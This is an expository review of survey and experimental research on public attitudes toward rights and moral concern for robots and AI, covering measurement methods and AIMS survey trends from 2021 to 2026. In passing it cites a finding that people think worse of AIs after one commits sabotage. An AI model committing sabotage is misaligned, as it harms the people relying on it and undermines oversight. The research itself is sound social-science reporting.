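People might oppose letting robots own property or enter contracts because they mistakenly believe that only humans can have legal rights. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, tested whether correcting this belief would change minds. They asked 1,270 Americans about 11 rights for future robots or AI programs, showed them one of four presentations, and then asked again. Participants spent just over a minute and a half on the presentation, on average.

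The scale runs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the averages combine all four presentations.

| Right | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 |
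| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 |
| Entering into contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 |

Freedom from cruelty was the only right that people favoured on average, and they favoured it only slightly. A smaller sample of 164 people, chosen to match the US population, ranked the rights in much the same order.

The most effective presentation gave examples of nonhumans with legal rights, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River, and raised support by 0.44 standard deviations. Explaining directly that legal personhood isn't only for humans raised it by 0.28. Support rose less after presentations on scholars' disagreements about who qualifies for personhood (0.14) and on the limited rights of women and slaves in the past and of children today (0.13).

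Lima and colleagues acknowledge that their presentations were somewhat one-sided. They also had no group that answered twice without seeing a presentation, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped for. Lima and colleagues think this unlikely because the changes were consistently positive, but participants who wanted to please them would also have changed their answers in a consistent direction. The differences between presentations are more convincing evidence of an effect. People who read about women and slaves also answered the same questions twice but hardly changed their answers, so the examples of companies and rivers probably had some effect of their own. Those examples changed answers most on the rights to sue, make contracts and hold assets, which companies have. We would expect this if people had learned something about the law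 without changing their minds about what robots are like.

The wording of a statement mattered about as much as the most effective presentation. Some participants read statements that used the word "right", such as "Robots should have the right to privacy", and others read statements that did not. Support for protection from cruelty was at least 0.39 standard deviations lower when the statement called it a right. Lima and colleagues infer that people oppose cruelty to machines but don't see a right as a reasonable way to prevent it. They included this item because of a proposal by the robot ethics researcher Kate Darling, who extends Kant's argument about cruelty to animals to social robots. Someone who agrees with Darling can want a ban on cruelty while believing that nobody owes a robot anything.

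### Machines that can feel by definition

Most respondents doubt that robots feel, so surveys about ordinary robots can't show what people think a feeling robot would be owed. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) avoided this problem by asking 1,061 American adults about "sentient artificial intelligence", defined as capable of feeling pleasure and pain. They also asked about eight other groups. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how much the law protects each group and how much it should. They also said whether each group includes at least some "persons" and whether it should be able to sue in at least some cases.

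| | Protection now | Protection it should have | Includes "persons" | Should be able to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI | 24 | 50 | 33% | 35% |
| Corporations | 80 | 48 | 54% | 67% |
| Animals | 41 | 73 | 48% | 48% |
| The environment | 40 | 85 | 54% | 61% |
| People in the country | 62 | 94 | 91% | 91% |

Martínez and Winter conclude that people don't regard the capacity to feel pleasure and pain as enough for legal rights. The figures for the environment suggest that people don't regard it as necessary either. People wanted more protection for the environment than for animals or sentient AI, even though rivers and trees can't feel.

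People wanted about the same amount of protection for corporations as for sentient AI, but were almost twice as likely to say that corporations should be able to sue. Being able to sue is a legal power, and people evidently don't grant such powers according to how much they want to protect an entity.

The study's figures of about a third are for personhood and lawsuits, while the average respondent wanted sentient AI to have twice as much protection as they thought it has now. Gerdes and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the study to mean that most people oppose legal protection for intelligent machines. The personhood figures are also hard to interpret. Nine percent of respondents did not endorse the statement that people in their own country include some persons, which suggests that the question confused some of them. Others may have counted unions and corporations as including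 persons because people work there.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers about more specific rights (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Respondents had to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain.

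| Such an AI system should… | Public: agree | Public: disagree | AI researchers: agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 24% | 48% |
| Have "computing rights" (such as energy and updates) | 49% | 29% | 35% |
| Have legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% | 57% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% |
| Act freely, outside others' control | 33% | 51% | 29% |
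| Answer for its actions | 77% | 10% | 74% |

The public again preferred functional rights to political ones, but by a much smaller margin than in de Graaf and colleagues' survey. Support for energy and updates was far below 80 percent. People may view an AI system differently when it needn't have a body, and the name "computing rights" makes the item sound less like routine maintenance. Large majorities in both samples would hold such a system accountable, so people are more willing to give a machine duties than rights, even when they suppose it has experiences.

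About a third of the public supports political rights or personhood in all three surveys: roughly 35 percent in de Graaf and colleagues' survey, 33 percent in Martínez and Winter's, and 36 percent in Dreksler and colleagues'. The first survey asked about robots in general, and the other two asked about machines that can feel. The questions and samples differ too much for a strict comparison, but nothing here suggests that people would grant robots the vote if they were convinced that robots feel.

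Subjective experience made more difference to direct concern for AI. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. Among the public, 22 percent agreed for AI without subjective experience, 43 percent for AI with it, and 91 percent for animals. The same people answered all three questions, so differences between samples can't explain the results.

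### Which rights follow from being able to be wronged?

Step 1 of the simple argument is that people grant rights to a being when they think someone could wrong it, and the argument requires that they grant rights *only* then. None of the surveys included a question about whether anyone could wrong a robot, so we have to use belief that robots can feel as a proxy. We can still ask which of the listed rights would follow if someone could wrong a robot.

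| Right | Does it follow from being able to be wronged? | Other grounds for granting or refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from cruelty | Yes | Granting: the owner's property, or the abuser's character |
| Energy and updates | Only if going without them is bad for the robot | Granting: the robot is useless without them |
| Not being shut down for good | Disputed | Refusing: owners want to replace old machines |
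| A fair trial | Only if people also hold the robot responsible | Granting: a trial may show who was really at fault |
| Pay and choice of work | Only if the robot has aims of its own | Refusing: the owner has already paid for it |
| Voting | No; a baby can be wronged but cannot vote | Refusing: humans want to stay in control |
| Contracts, assets and lawsuits | No; companies have these rights | Granting: they make it easier to settle debts and damage |

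The clearest difference in people's answers is between freedom from cruelty and the right to life. Respondents to the survey by Lima and colleagues leaned in favour of protecting machines from cruelty but put the right to life next to last. In de Graaf and colleagues' survey, freedom from abuse was grouped with energy and updates, while the right not to be terminated was grouped with voting. Many people similarly object to cruelty to farm animals but still eat meat. If respondents think of robots this way, they could reject a right to life for robots and still believe that it is possible to wrong one.

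Freedom from cruelty is therefore the only right on these lists that tests step 1 fairly, and people can support even that on other grounds. Yang and colleagues asked participants whether society should have rules or laws to protect robots. Among the less progressive half, who gave relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, roughly 40 percent of those who had watched one of the kicking videos supported some form of protection. Others set conditions. One would support laws if robots "become sentient", which fits step 1. Another thought protection would be due once people bring robots into their homes "as family members", which is much closer to Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's social-relational view.

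Step 1 is false as a claim about rights in general. People accept rights to electricity and updates for machines that they think feel little, and they become more open to letting robots make contracts and own assets after learning that companies can. Step 1 is more plausible for protection from cruelty, because believing that a machine can feel gives people a reason to protect it for its own sake. But many people would refuse legal protection even to a machine they believed could feel, so they must require more than the ability to feel or have other reasons for refusing.

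## How willingness is measured, and what can go wrong

De Graaf and colleagues found much more support for giving robots energy and updates than Dreksler and colleagues found for giving the same things to AI systems. The two teams used different wording and asked different people about different machines, so nobody can say what caused the gap. Results would be easier to compare if researchers used the same questionnaire, and several teams have each developed one. Psychologists call such a questionnaire a scale, and its statements or questions are called items. Researchers combine the answers into a score.

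### Building a scale

Researchers building a scale first define what they want to measure. They then write many more items than they need and give them to several hundred people. After a factor analysis, they drop the items that fit no group or fit several. Some items will survive by luck, so careful researchers repeat the analysis with new people.

The team also checks reliability, which includes how closely the items agree with one another. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha. If the answers to each item are about equally spread out, it is roughly

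α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.7. Pauketat and Anthis tried to measure how far people see AIs as a threat to human identity, but their four items had an alpha of only 0.37. Dropping one item raised it to 0.50, which was still too low to say much about the effects of this kind of threat.

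Alpha also rises with the number of items. Ladak and colleagues measured moral patiency with two questions, about how wrong it would be to harm the entity and how much moral concern it deserves. Alpha was 0.88, which implies that the two answers correlated at about 0.79. A 19-item scale would reach the same alpha with an average correlation of only 0.28. A high alpha on a long scale is therefore weak evidence that all its items measure the same thing.

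A scale can be reliable, giving consistent scores, and still measure the wrong thing. To test its validity, researchers check whether its scores correlate with scores on related measures and predict other things people think or do.

In *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* (2019), Nomura, Kanda and Yamada tested a scale of beliefs about whether a robot has moral standing, deserves care and merits protection. Among 200 people online, scores on the scale predicted intentions to behave helpfully. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the intentions were also survey answers, and people who feel warmly towards robots will tend to answer both sets of questions favourably. A harder test would be whether the scores predict who stops to help a robot that has fallen over.

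### Four scales

Experts have reviewed four scales for an online database at George Mason University. They use a checklist of 13 questions, such as whether the developers defined what they were measuring and whether they had at least ten respondents for each initial item.

Banks and Bowman's Perceived Moral Patiency scale did best, meeting 12 of the 13 criteria, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)*. Banks and Bowman define perceived moral patiency as how far robots "warrant moral consideration". The scale has three items for each of the six moral foundations that Banks used for the stories about Ray.

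Banks's earlier Perceived Moral Agency scale has ten items in two groups, according to the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Agency Scale (PMA)*. One group concerns the machine's morality, and the other its dependence on programming or human control. Agreeing that a machine is dependent counts against its agency. Keeping the groups separate is useful because people may think both that the care robot refused to give the sedative for a good moral reason and that it could only follow its program.

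Katz and Mays (2024) developed the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale with a colleague. It has 19 items on rights, five on responsibilities and six on capabilities. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database judged that the final items do not capture the construct as its developers defined it (*Robot's Rights and Responsibilities Scale*). They gave no reason, but the definition they quoted concerns attitudes to "robot rights entitlement", and 11 of the 30 items are not about rights. For example, people can agree that "It is OK to create robots that can jump higher than any person can" without thinking that anyone owes a robot anything.

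| Scale | What people judge | Sample item | Criteria met, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Moral Patiency | What consideration a robot should receive | "This robot should have a devoted protector." | 12 |
| Perceived Moral Agency | Whether a machine is moral, and whether it depends on humans | Not in the database | 11 |
| Robot Rights and Responsibilities | What robots may claim, what they owe, and what people may build | "Robots should be allowed to serve on juries." | 11 |
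| Moral Concern for Robots, 2019 version | Whether a robot has standing and deserves care and protection | Not in the 2019 paper | 5 |

The last column mostly shows how thoroughly researchers carried out and reported the standard steps. The HRI Scale Database's *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots (MCRS)* (2024) gives the Moral Concern for Robots Scale a low mark, partly because the scale's two-page paper leaves out a definition and the final items. A scale with a high mark may still not suit a particular question.

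### One respondent, two scales

Suppose Ruth wants people to treat robots kindly but would never let one vote. She answers the patiency scale and the rights scale, both of which run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Her scores might look like this.

| Group of items | Sample item | Ruth's average |
|---|---|---|
| Patiency: care | "This robot should be engaged in conversation." | 5.7 |
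| Patiency: loyalty | "This robot should have someone who always has their back." | 5.7 |
| Patiency: authority | "This robot should be obeyed." | 4.0 |
| Patiency: purity | "This robot should be protected from violent or lewd media." | 4.0 |
| Patiency: fairness | "This robot should be treated as an equal." | 2.0 |
| Patiency: liberty | "This robot should be freed from control by others." | 1.3 |
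| All 18 patiency items | | 3.8 |
| Rights | "Robots should be allowed to vote." | 1.9 |
| Responsibilities | "Robots have a responsibility to respect human life." | 7.0 |
| Capabilities | "It is OK to create robots that can move like people." | 6.0 |

Ruth's overall patiency score is just below neutral, although she has strong views in both directions, so researchers who report only the total would miss nearly everything distinctive about her. Even her 4.0 for authority is misleading, because it averages a 6 for respecting the robot, a 5 for admiring its skills and a 1 for obeying it.

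On the rights items, Ruth looks hostile to robots, and a man who enjoys kicking them might score about the same. Averaging all 30 items would be even more misleading. Ruth would get 3.6, while someone who thinks robots owe us everything and should get nothing in return could get 3.2 by giving 7s for responsibilities and capabilities.

Neither scale includes a plain statement that people should not hurt robots. The care items concern a robot's opinions, conversation and goals. The closest rights item would let robots sue "anyone who commits crimes against them", and Ruth rejects that item because she doesn't want robots in court. Support for a right against cruelty is the fairest test of whether people grant rights to beings they think can be wronged. Ladak and colleagues ask how wrong it would be to harm the entity, which tests this better than either long scale does. Researchers would still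 need to ask whether the harm would be wrong for the entity's sake or for someone else's.

### Which robot, and can it feel?

Both Dreksler and colleagues and Martínez and Winter asked survey respondents to suppose that a machine can feel. Surveys of this kind are a poor guide to what rights people would grant the machines they expect to meet.

Some people may also refuse to assume that an AI is sentient when a question tells them to. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 percent of American adults in a 2023 survey said AI could never be sentient. The same survey included questions about what sentient AIs deserve, and we don't know whether these people answered about an imaginary being or about robots as they believe them to be.

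The wording of a survey item can also make it hard to disagree with. One example is "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong", since torture implies a victim who suffers. It is better to ask each person how likely it is that a particular machine can feel, and then what people would owe it if it could. Researchers can then check whether people who think the machine cannot possibly feel answer the second question differently from everyone else.

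Adding the word "sentient" can change answers a lot. In 2023, 27 percent of participants in Anthis and colleagues' research supported legal rights for "robots/AIs", and 38 percent supported them for sentient ones. Agreement that it is wrong to damage them physically without their consent rose from 46 to 65 percent with the added word, but support for campaigns against exploiting them rose only from 53 to 56 percent, which could be chance. Separate samples answered the two versions during overlapping periods of a few months. Both samples resembled the US population, so the wording is the most likely cause of the differences, but randomly assigning the versions within one survey would test this better.

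Even when a survey defines its terms, people can picture very different machines. Anthis and colleagues defined "robots/AIs" broadly enough to include robots, virtual copies of human brains and programs without a body. When they asked how much moral concern people should show for particular types, the averages on a five-point scale were 3.34 for humanlike companion robots, 2.66 for cleaning robots and 2.46 for video game characters. If people picture a companion robot in one survey and a cleaning robot in another, the results could differ by more than half a point without any difference in opinion.

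If a question doesn't specify whether it is about existing or future artificial beings, respondents may also answer with different times in mind. Pauketat and Anthis asked whether artificial beings' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (definitely). The average was 1.92 for existing beings and 3.15 for future ones.

Researchers can avoid this problem by showing people a particular robot instead of leaving them to imagine one. Yang and colleagues showed each participant one of three videos, so everyone in a group judged the same machine. But the results may then depend on peculiarities of that robot, so researchers need several examples of each kind. They can also compare robots with something more familiar, such as animals. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, participants judged how someone had treated a robot in a video and then considered the same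 actions towards an animal. This helps to separate people who condemn almost any rough treatment from those who condemn it for animals but not for robots.

The same questionnaire has a more ordinary fault, because one question covers both whether society should have rules about how people treat robots and whether robots should have legal protection. Someone who wants a rule against kicking robots but no legal status for them could not answer yes or no. Researchers should ask about the two separately.

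### People who agree with everything

Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, out of politeness or to finish sooner. For all 18 patiency items and all 19 rights items, agreeing means being in favour of giving robots something, so these people will appear to be strong supporters of robots.

The standard remedy is to include some items that say the opposite and reverse their scores, as Aquino and Reed did in their moral identity questionnaire. This works only if the items are opposites. Pauketat and Anthis wrote six items about campaigning on AI rights and intended three to be reversed. One of these was about signing a petition to protect people from harmful robots. The researchers expected supporters of AI rights to refuse to sign it, but people who would campaign for AIs tended to say they would campaign against harmful ones too. The researchers had to drop all three reversed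 items.

Agreement bias could explain this, but the answers may also have been sincere. Someone who likes signing petitions, or who wants both people and robots to be safe, could support both causes. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that seeing both kinds of item together may have confused participants. A better test of agreement bias would pair "It is wrong to kick a robot for fun" with "It is fine to kick a robot for fun", since nobody can sensibly agree with both.

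### Paid volunteers and translated questions

Many of these studies rely on people who take online surveys for money. Pauketat and Anthis's sample from Prolific was fairly liberal, and its average age was 34. Only 22 of the 283 people were 58 or older. Their support for AI rights averaged 1.81 out of 5, compared with 2.68 in the youngest group, aged 18 to 25. A sample with the same share of older people as the United States would probably have shown less support.

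Anthis and colleagues reduced this problem by recruiting participants to match census figures and then weighting the answers. If too few people in a sample are under 35, for example, their answers each count for slightly more. The procedure adjusts for characteristics such as age, gender and income in turn, and repeats until the sample matches the population on all of them. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that researchers have measured. The participants came from commercial survey panels, and people who join these may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and income. Surveying some people by post or telephone would help to test this.

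Researchers usually exclude people who fail attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. These checks catch careless people but probably not people who let a chatbot fill in the survey.

International comparisons also depend on translation. The Japanese word *kokoro* can mean heart, mind or spirit, so a Japanese speaker could say that a robot has *kokoro* without meaning what an English speaker means by "mind". People in some countries may also choose the ends of a rating scale more readily than people in others. Either problem could contribute to differences like the one Ikari and colleagues found between Japan and the United States.

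Researchers usually check a translated survey by having a second translator translate the questions back into the original language, then comparing the two versions. This catches mistranslations but not differences in how people use a rating scale. To detect those, researchers can test whether people with the same overall level of concern answer each item similarly in both languages. They can also ask about the same mistreatment of a human and see whether the difference between countries is just as large.

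### Ratings and choices

Ratings are easy to collect, and they show whether people lean for or against something. Their main weakness is that respondents don't have to say what they would give up for the things they approve of. A respondent can give the same high rating to kindness towards robots, better playgrounds and lower taxes without having to choose between them.

In a forced choice, Ruth would have to set priorities. A researcher might ask whether the city should spend its last $10,000 on enforcing a ban on robot abuse or on mending a playground. She would probably choose the playground. Her choice would show which she values more, but not how much, if at all, she values the ban.

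Conjoint experiments use many such choices to separate the effects of different features. Ratings of familiar robots couldn't do this so easily, because those robots differ in many ways at once. Some people may think that neither being could be wronged, so researchers could let them answer "neither", or ask how wrong it would be to harm the being they chose. The descriptions can also combine features in odd ways, and people may respond to a listed feature that they would hardly notice in a real machine.

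All these methods measure what people say. Watching what people do can show whether they accept a loss or inconvenience, but the reason for their behaviour is often unclear. Someone may spare a robot because they pity it, because they fear breaking it, or because a researcher is in the room.

### The robot rights petition

In *Attitudes, Prior Interaction, And Petitioner Credibility Predict Support*, Spence, Edwards and Edwards (2018) asked people whether they would sign a petition about robot rights. According to Anthis and colleagues, 167 undergraduates watched a video in which either a human or a robot made the request, and 46 percent said they would sign. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 8 percentage points either way, and students are not typical of the public.

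Whether a human or Pepper, a humanoid robot, did the asking made no reliable difference to participants' willingness to sign, and neither did the participant's gender. The reliable predictors were negative attitudes towards robots, earlier interaction with robots, and how credible the petitioner seemed. The effect of credibility suggests that willingness to sign partly reflects trust in whoever is asking.

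Spence and colleagues describe the study as measuring support for *considering* the rights of robots. A person can want a debate without having taken a side, so the result doesn't show that nearly half the students wanted robots to have rights. The students also only said that they would sign, which is closer to behaviour than a rating is but is still a stated intention. A stronger test would be to give students a real petition, with their names visible to others, and count the signatures.

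### When money is at stake

Pauketat and Anthis's participants could donate from their two-dollar bonus, so giving had a real cost. Support for policies protecting AIs correlated with the amount donated at only 0.13, accounting for less than 2 percent of the variation in donations. Willingness to campaign for AI rights correlated with the amount donated at 0.10, which was not reliably different from zero.

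Most of the donations went to animal charities, so this was not a fair test of whether the gap between attitudes and conduct is as wide as it looks. A single donation is also a rough measure of generosity, since it may depend on how much someone needs two dollars that day. A better test would let people pay for something that benefits a robot directly, and offer the choice several times.

*Moral Concern for AI* comes closer to this with an experiment, the AI Harm Game. In each of three rounds, 498 Americans could harm the chatbot GPT-4o for a small bonus. If they did, it vividly simulated suffering, and if they refused, it thanked them. Participants were generally sceptical that AIs can suffer, but on average they harmed the chatbot in only 1.4 of the three rounds and became less willing to harm it in later rounds.

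People who tossed a coin in each round would average 1.5, so we can learn little from the average alone. But the choices do not seem to have been random, because participants who scored higher on selfishness and psychopathy were more willing to harm the chatbot, and women and older people were less willing.

*Moral Concern for AI* concludes that many people hesitate to harm responsive AIs even if they don't think the AIs are conscious. This is probably right, but people may hesitate for reasons other than concern for the machine. Some participants may have preferred a thank-you to a page of unpleasant text, which would also explain why they did less harm after seeing what happened. To test this, researchers could have the chatbot produce the same text about a character in a story. They could also raise the bonus to see how much people will give up.

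The chatbot in the game also behaved unusually. *Reluctance to Harm AI*, which describes a similar game with 394 people, notes that most large language models do not claim to have subjective experiences. People may be less reluctant to harm a chatbot that never complains.

People may therefore act with less concern for AIs than their stated attitudes suggest, or with more. Some may support protection for AIs in a survey but give almost nothing. Others may deny that a chatbot feels but still turn down a bonus to avoid hurting it, even though their answers to a mind perception questionnaire might lead a researcher to expect them to take the money every time.

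### Comforting a chatbot

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, measured both what people said they would do and how they behaved. Their 244 participants labelled 20 pictures with a chatbot's help. The chatbot got the first 12 right and the rest wrong. It then apologised and blamed dust, poor cooling and long working hours. The chatbot was either "AI-Bot-002", with a robotic picture, or "Jamie", with a human silhouette. It also used either emotional or factual language, with or without emojis. All participants knew it was an AI.

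Each participant exchanged four rounds of messages with the chatbot. Two researchers scored the 976 messages for emotional support from 1 to 9, where 1 to 3 meant no support. Participants later rated their willingness to help the chatbot with its troubles, for example by correcting a wrong label.

People comforted Jamie, which had a human name and picture, more than AI-Bot-002. Typical scores were about 2.9 and 2.4, converted back from the logarithmic scale of the published averages. But the name and picture did not reliably change how willing people said they were to help. Emojis likewise increased comforting but not stated willingness to help, while emotional language increased both.

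The study shows that a small change in design can affect how people behave without reliably affecting their answers to a related question. But it doesn't show that people misreported their intentions, because comforting a chatbot and correcting its labels are different kinds of help. Stated willingness was also measured with a single question, which makes small effects harder to detect than in an average of four messages. Asking people beforehand whether they would comfort a chatbot would give a direct comparison.

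Willingness to help averaged 3.94 out of 5, but the typical message offered no emotional support. Even when the chatbot had a human name and used emotional language and emojis, the typical score was only about 4.4, near the bottom of the range for limited support. Comforting it would have taken only a few kind words, so this is a reason to be cautious about friendly ratings.

### When attitudes matter more than conduct

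Anthis and colleagues argue that attitudes are worth studying not only to predict behaviour. Many people vote for compulsory recycling, although few recycled before it was compulsory. If asked whether policy should follow their opinions or their habits, they would often choose their opinions.

A person might take the bonus in the AI Harm Game and still vote for a law that forbids such games, just as someone who eats cheap eggs can vote to ban battery cages. Researchers who want to predict how people will treat a robot at home should watch them with one. A well-worded question may be a better guide to which laws people would accept, especially if it mentions what the law would cost.

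## How American opinion moved between 2021 and 2026

To track changes in opinion, researchers on the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey have put the same questions to five samples of Americans, the first a year before the release of ChatGPT. Between 2021 and 2026, concern for sentient AIs fell and worry about AI rose, while the share of people who think some AI is already sentient hardly changed.

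### The survey and its question about rights

The latest results appear in *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), published by the Sentience Institute, the American nonprofit think tank that runs the survey. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reports that the institute's stated goal is to expand humanity's moral circle, so it would presumably have liked concern for AIs to grow. Concern fell instead, which is some reason to trust the results.

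Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that the first wave was meant to set a baseline for later comparisons and to test researchers' predictions about the public. People showed more moral concern for sentient AIs than the team had predicted. If they had been much more hostile to AI rights than expected, the team might have put more effort into finding out why.

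The five waves had 1,232 respondents in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. A supplementary survey in 2023 also had 1,099 respondents, so a total of 3,500 can refer to either the first three waves or the three surveys from 2021 and 2023.

The rights item reads "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs" and doesn't specify which rights. Respondents choose one of six answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or "no opinion". The published percentages are the share of respondents with an opinion who at least somewhat agree. In 2021, about 18 percent chose "no opinion" on items of this kind. If that share was similar in 2026, the reported 31 percent support for legal rights represents about a quarter of everyone surveyed.

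### How large the changes are

Random samples differ from one another by luck. The standard error is the typical size of such differences, and for a change between two separate samples it is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75 to 64 percent. With 1,232 and 1,344 respondents, the standard error is 1.8 points, so an 11-point fall is about six standard errors. Luck alone produces a change of more than two standard errors only about one time in twenty.

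This calculation slightly overstates the sample's precision, because weighting reduces the information in it. Pauketat and colleagues calculate that the 2021 sample was only as informative as 942 equally weighted respondents. Most of the percentages also exclude people with no opinion. The last column below allows for both problems, on the assumption that weighting reduced the information in the 2026 sample about as little as it did in 2024 and that as many people had no opinion as in 2021.

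| Share who agree | 2021 | 2026 | Change in standard errors | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% | −6.1 | −5.1 |
| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | 37% | −5.7 | −4.7 |
| Welfare standards should protect sentient AIs | 59% | 51% | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| Sentient AIs should have legal rights | 37% | 31% | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| The world should ban developing sentience in AIs | 58% | 69% | +5.8 | +4.9 |
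| AIs may be harmful | 69% | 82% | +7.7 | +6.6 |
| Some current AI is sentient | 18% | 17% | −0.7 | −0.6 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the fall in respect. The fall in support for legal rights is less certain, because the survey has 86 questions and about four would show a change of more than two standard errors even if nobody's opinion had changed. The fall in support is more believable because the three related items fell too, but the same people answered all four, so the results aren't independent.

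Gault describes the 82 percent as believing that sentient machines will be harmful, but the survey items say only that robots and AIs "may be harmful" and don't mention sentience.

Standard errors account only for chance in sampling, and the way researchers recruit people can matter as much. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares survey answers collected in late 2024 from the researchers' usual kind of sample and from 1,510 people on Prolific. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 66 percent in the usual sample and 57 percent on Prolific. A change in the mix of people who join survey panels between 2021 and 2026 could therefore have produced changes nearly as large as those in the table. But the Prolific sample showed less moral concern for AI and also less worry about it, so a shift towards people like them would not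 explain why moral concern fell while worry rose.

### Less concern, but no less belief in sentience

According to step 2 of the simple argument, people's concern for a machine depends on how much feeling they see in it. The Sentience Institute reports that more people saw emotions and feelings in AI in 2023 than in 2021, but that by 2026 the share had fallen back to its 2021 level. Yet fewer people thought sentient AIs deserved respect in 2026 than in 2021, so something other than perceived feeling must have lowered their concern.

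The survey items on respect, welfare standards and rights describe AIs that can suffer by definition, so a respondent's opinion of ChatGPT should not affect the answers. Taken literally, the results mean that people now grant less to a machine they have been told can suffer. But some respondents may be thinking of existing products instead. One, for example, dismissed AI tools as "non-living". Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, thinks people are reacting to sentient AIs "as if they were already here".

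Step 2 could still be true as a claim about differences between people. Taller people tend to weigh more, but a population can get heavier without getting taller. Likewise, people who see more feeling in AI may be more concerned for it than others in every survey wave, even if everyone's concern has dropped.

Opinion may also have changed while the 17 percent figure held steady. In 2024, 17 percent said that some existing AI was sentient, 45 percent said that none was, and 38 percent were not sure. If many people moved from "not sure" to "no" by 2026, belief in current sentience weakened even though the share who said "yes" stayed the same.

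### Why concern may have fallen

The institute's researchers favour the explanation that people feel threatened by AI. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) had already suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that attention to the risks of AI might come at the expense of moral consideration for it. This fits the findings that people grant less moral standing to dangerous animals and think worse of AIs in general after one of them commits sabotage. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

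The timing fits less well. Perceived threat from AI had already risen reliably between 2021 and 2023, but support for legal rights went from 37 to 38 percent. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell to 71 percent, though Pauketat and colleagues did not count this as a reliable change. Concern for animal-like companion robots rose. In 2021, people who were more cautious about developing sentient AI were no less concerned about how such AIs should be treated. Caution isn't the same as feeling threatened, but the two were correlated.

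Support for rights may have held steady at first, at 37 and then 38 percent, because two influences cancelled out. By 2023, people felt more threatened by AI, which could have lowered their concern for it, but they also attributed more feeling to it, which could have raised that concern. Perceived feeling then fell back while worry remained high, which could explain why support dropped to 31 percent. However, many other explanations could fit only three data points.

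What people fear also matters. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. A fraudster's use of a chatbot is no reason to think the chatbot deserves fewer rights. Other people may fear being replaced. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by taking over most tasks. Someone with this fear might oppose AI rights to protect humans' position, without thinking any AI is malicious.

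Support for a ban on developing sentience grew while support for welfare standards fell, which suggests fear more than compassion. A person could support a ban out of pity for the machines. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose proposal partly inspired the survey's items on bans, has called for a moratorium to prevent artificial suffering. But if pity were behind the increase, we would expect support for welfare standards to have risen too.

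Familiarity may have changed what people picture when they read the question. In 2021, many would have had to imagine a robot from a film. By May 2026, 65 percent of American adults were using a large language model every week, up from 52 percent in early 2025, according to Rainie and Anderson. The survey's wording stayed the same, but "sentient robots/AIs" may now bring to mind the program that drafts their emails or a customer service bot. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the researchers, told Gault that AI "is no longer just science fiction for people".

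Opinion may also depend on the type of AI people use. Pauketat (2026) suggests in *2025 End of Year Summary* that agents that carry out tasks on their own make people think about autonomy, while companions that express emotions make them think about sentience, and that the two provoke different reactions. If so, the spread of AI agents could make people more fearful without making them more likely to believe that machines can feel.

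The familiarity explanation fits poorly with the 2024 data, though, in which people with more exposure to AI showed more moral concern for it. In 2021, owning an AI or robotic device made no reliable difference, but exposure to AI and stories about it again went with more concern. If exposure affected everyone this way, concern should have risen as AI spread. Comparing people by exposure may mislead, because people who like AI probably seek it out, while many others now encounter it at work whether they want to or not. Still, these results don't support the claim at the top of Gault's article that people dislike AI more the more they interact with it.

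People also came to see AI as less socially connected to humans. The survey measures this by asking respondents to choose the pair of circles that best represents how connected humans are to each type of AI. If Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's relational view describes how people think, we would expect connection and concern to decline together. But people who turned against AI for some other reason would probably also choose circles that are farther apart.

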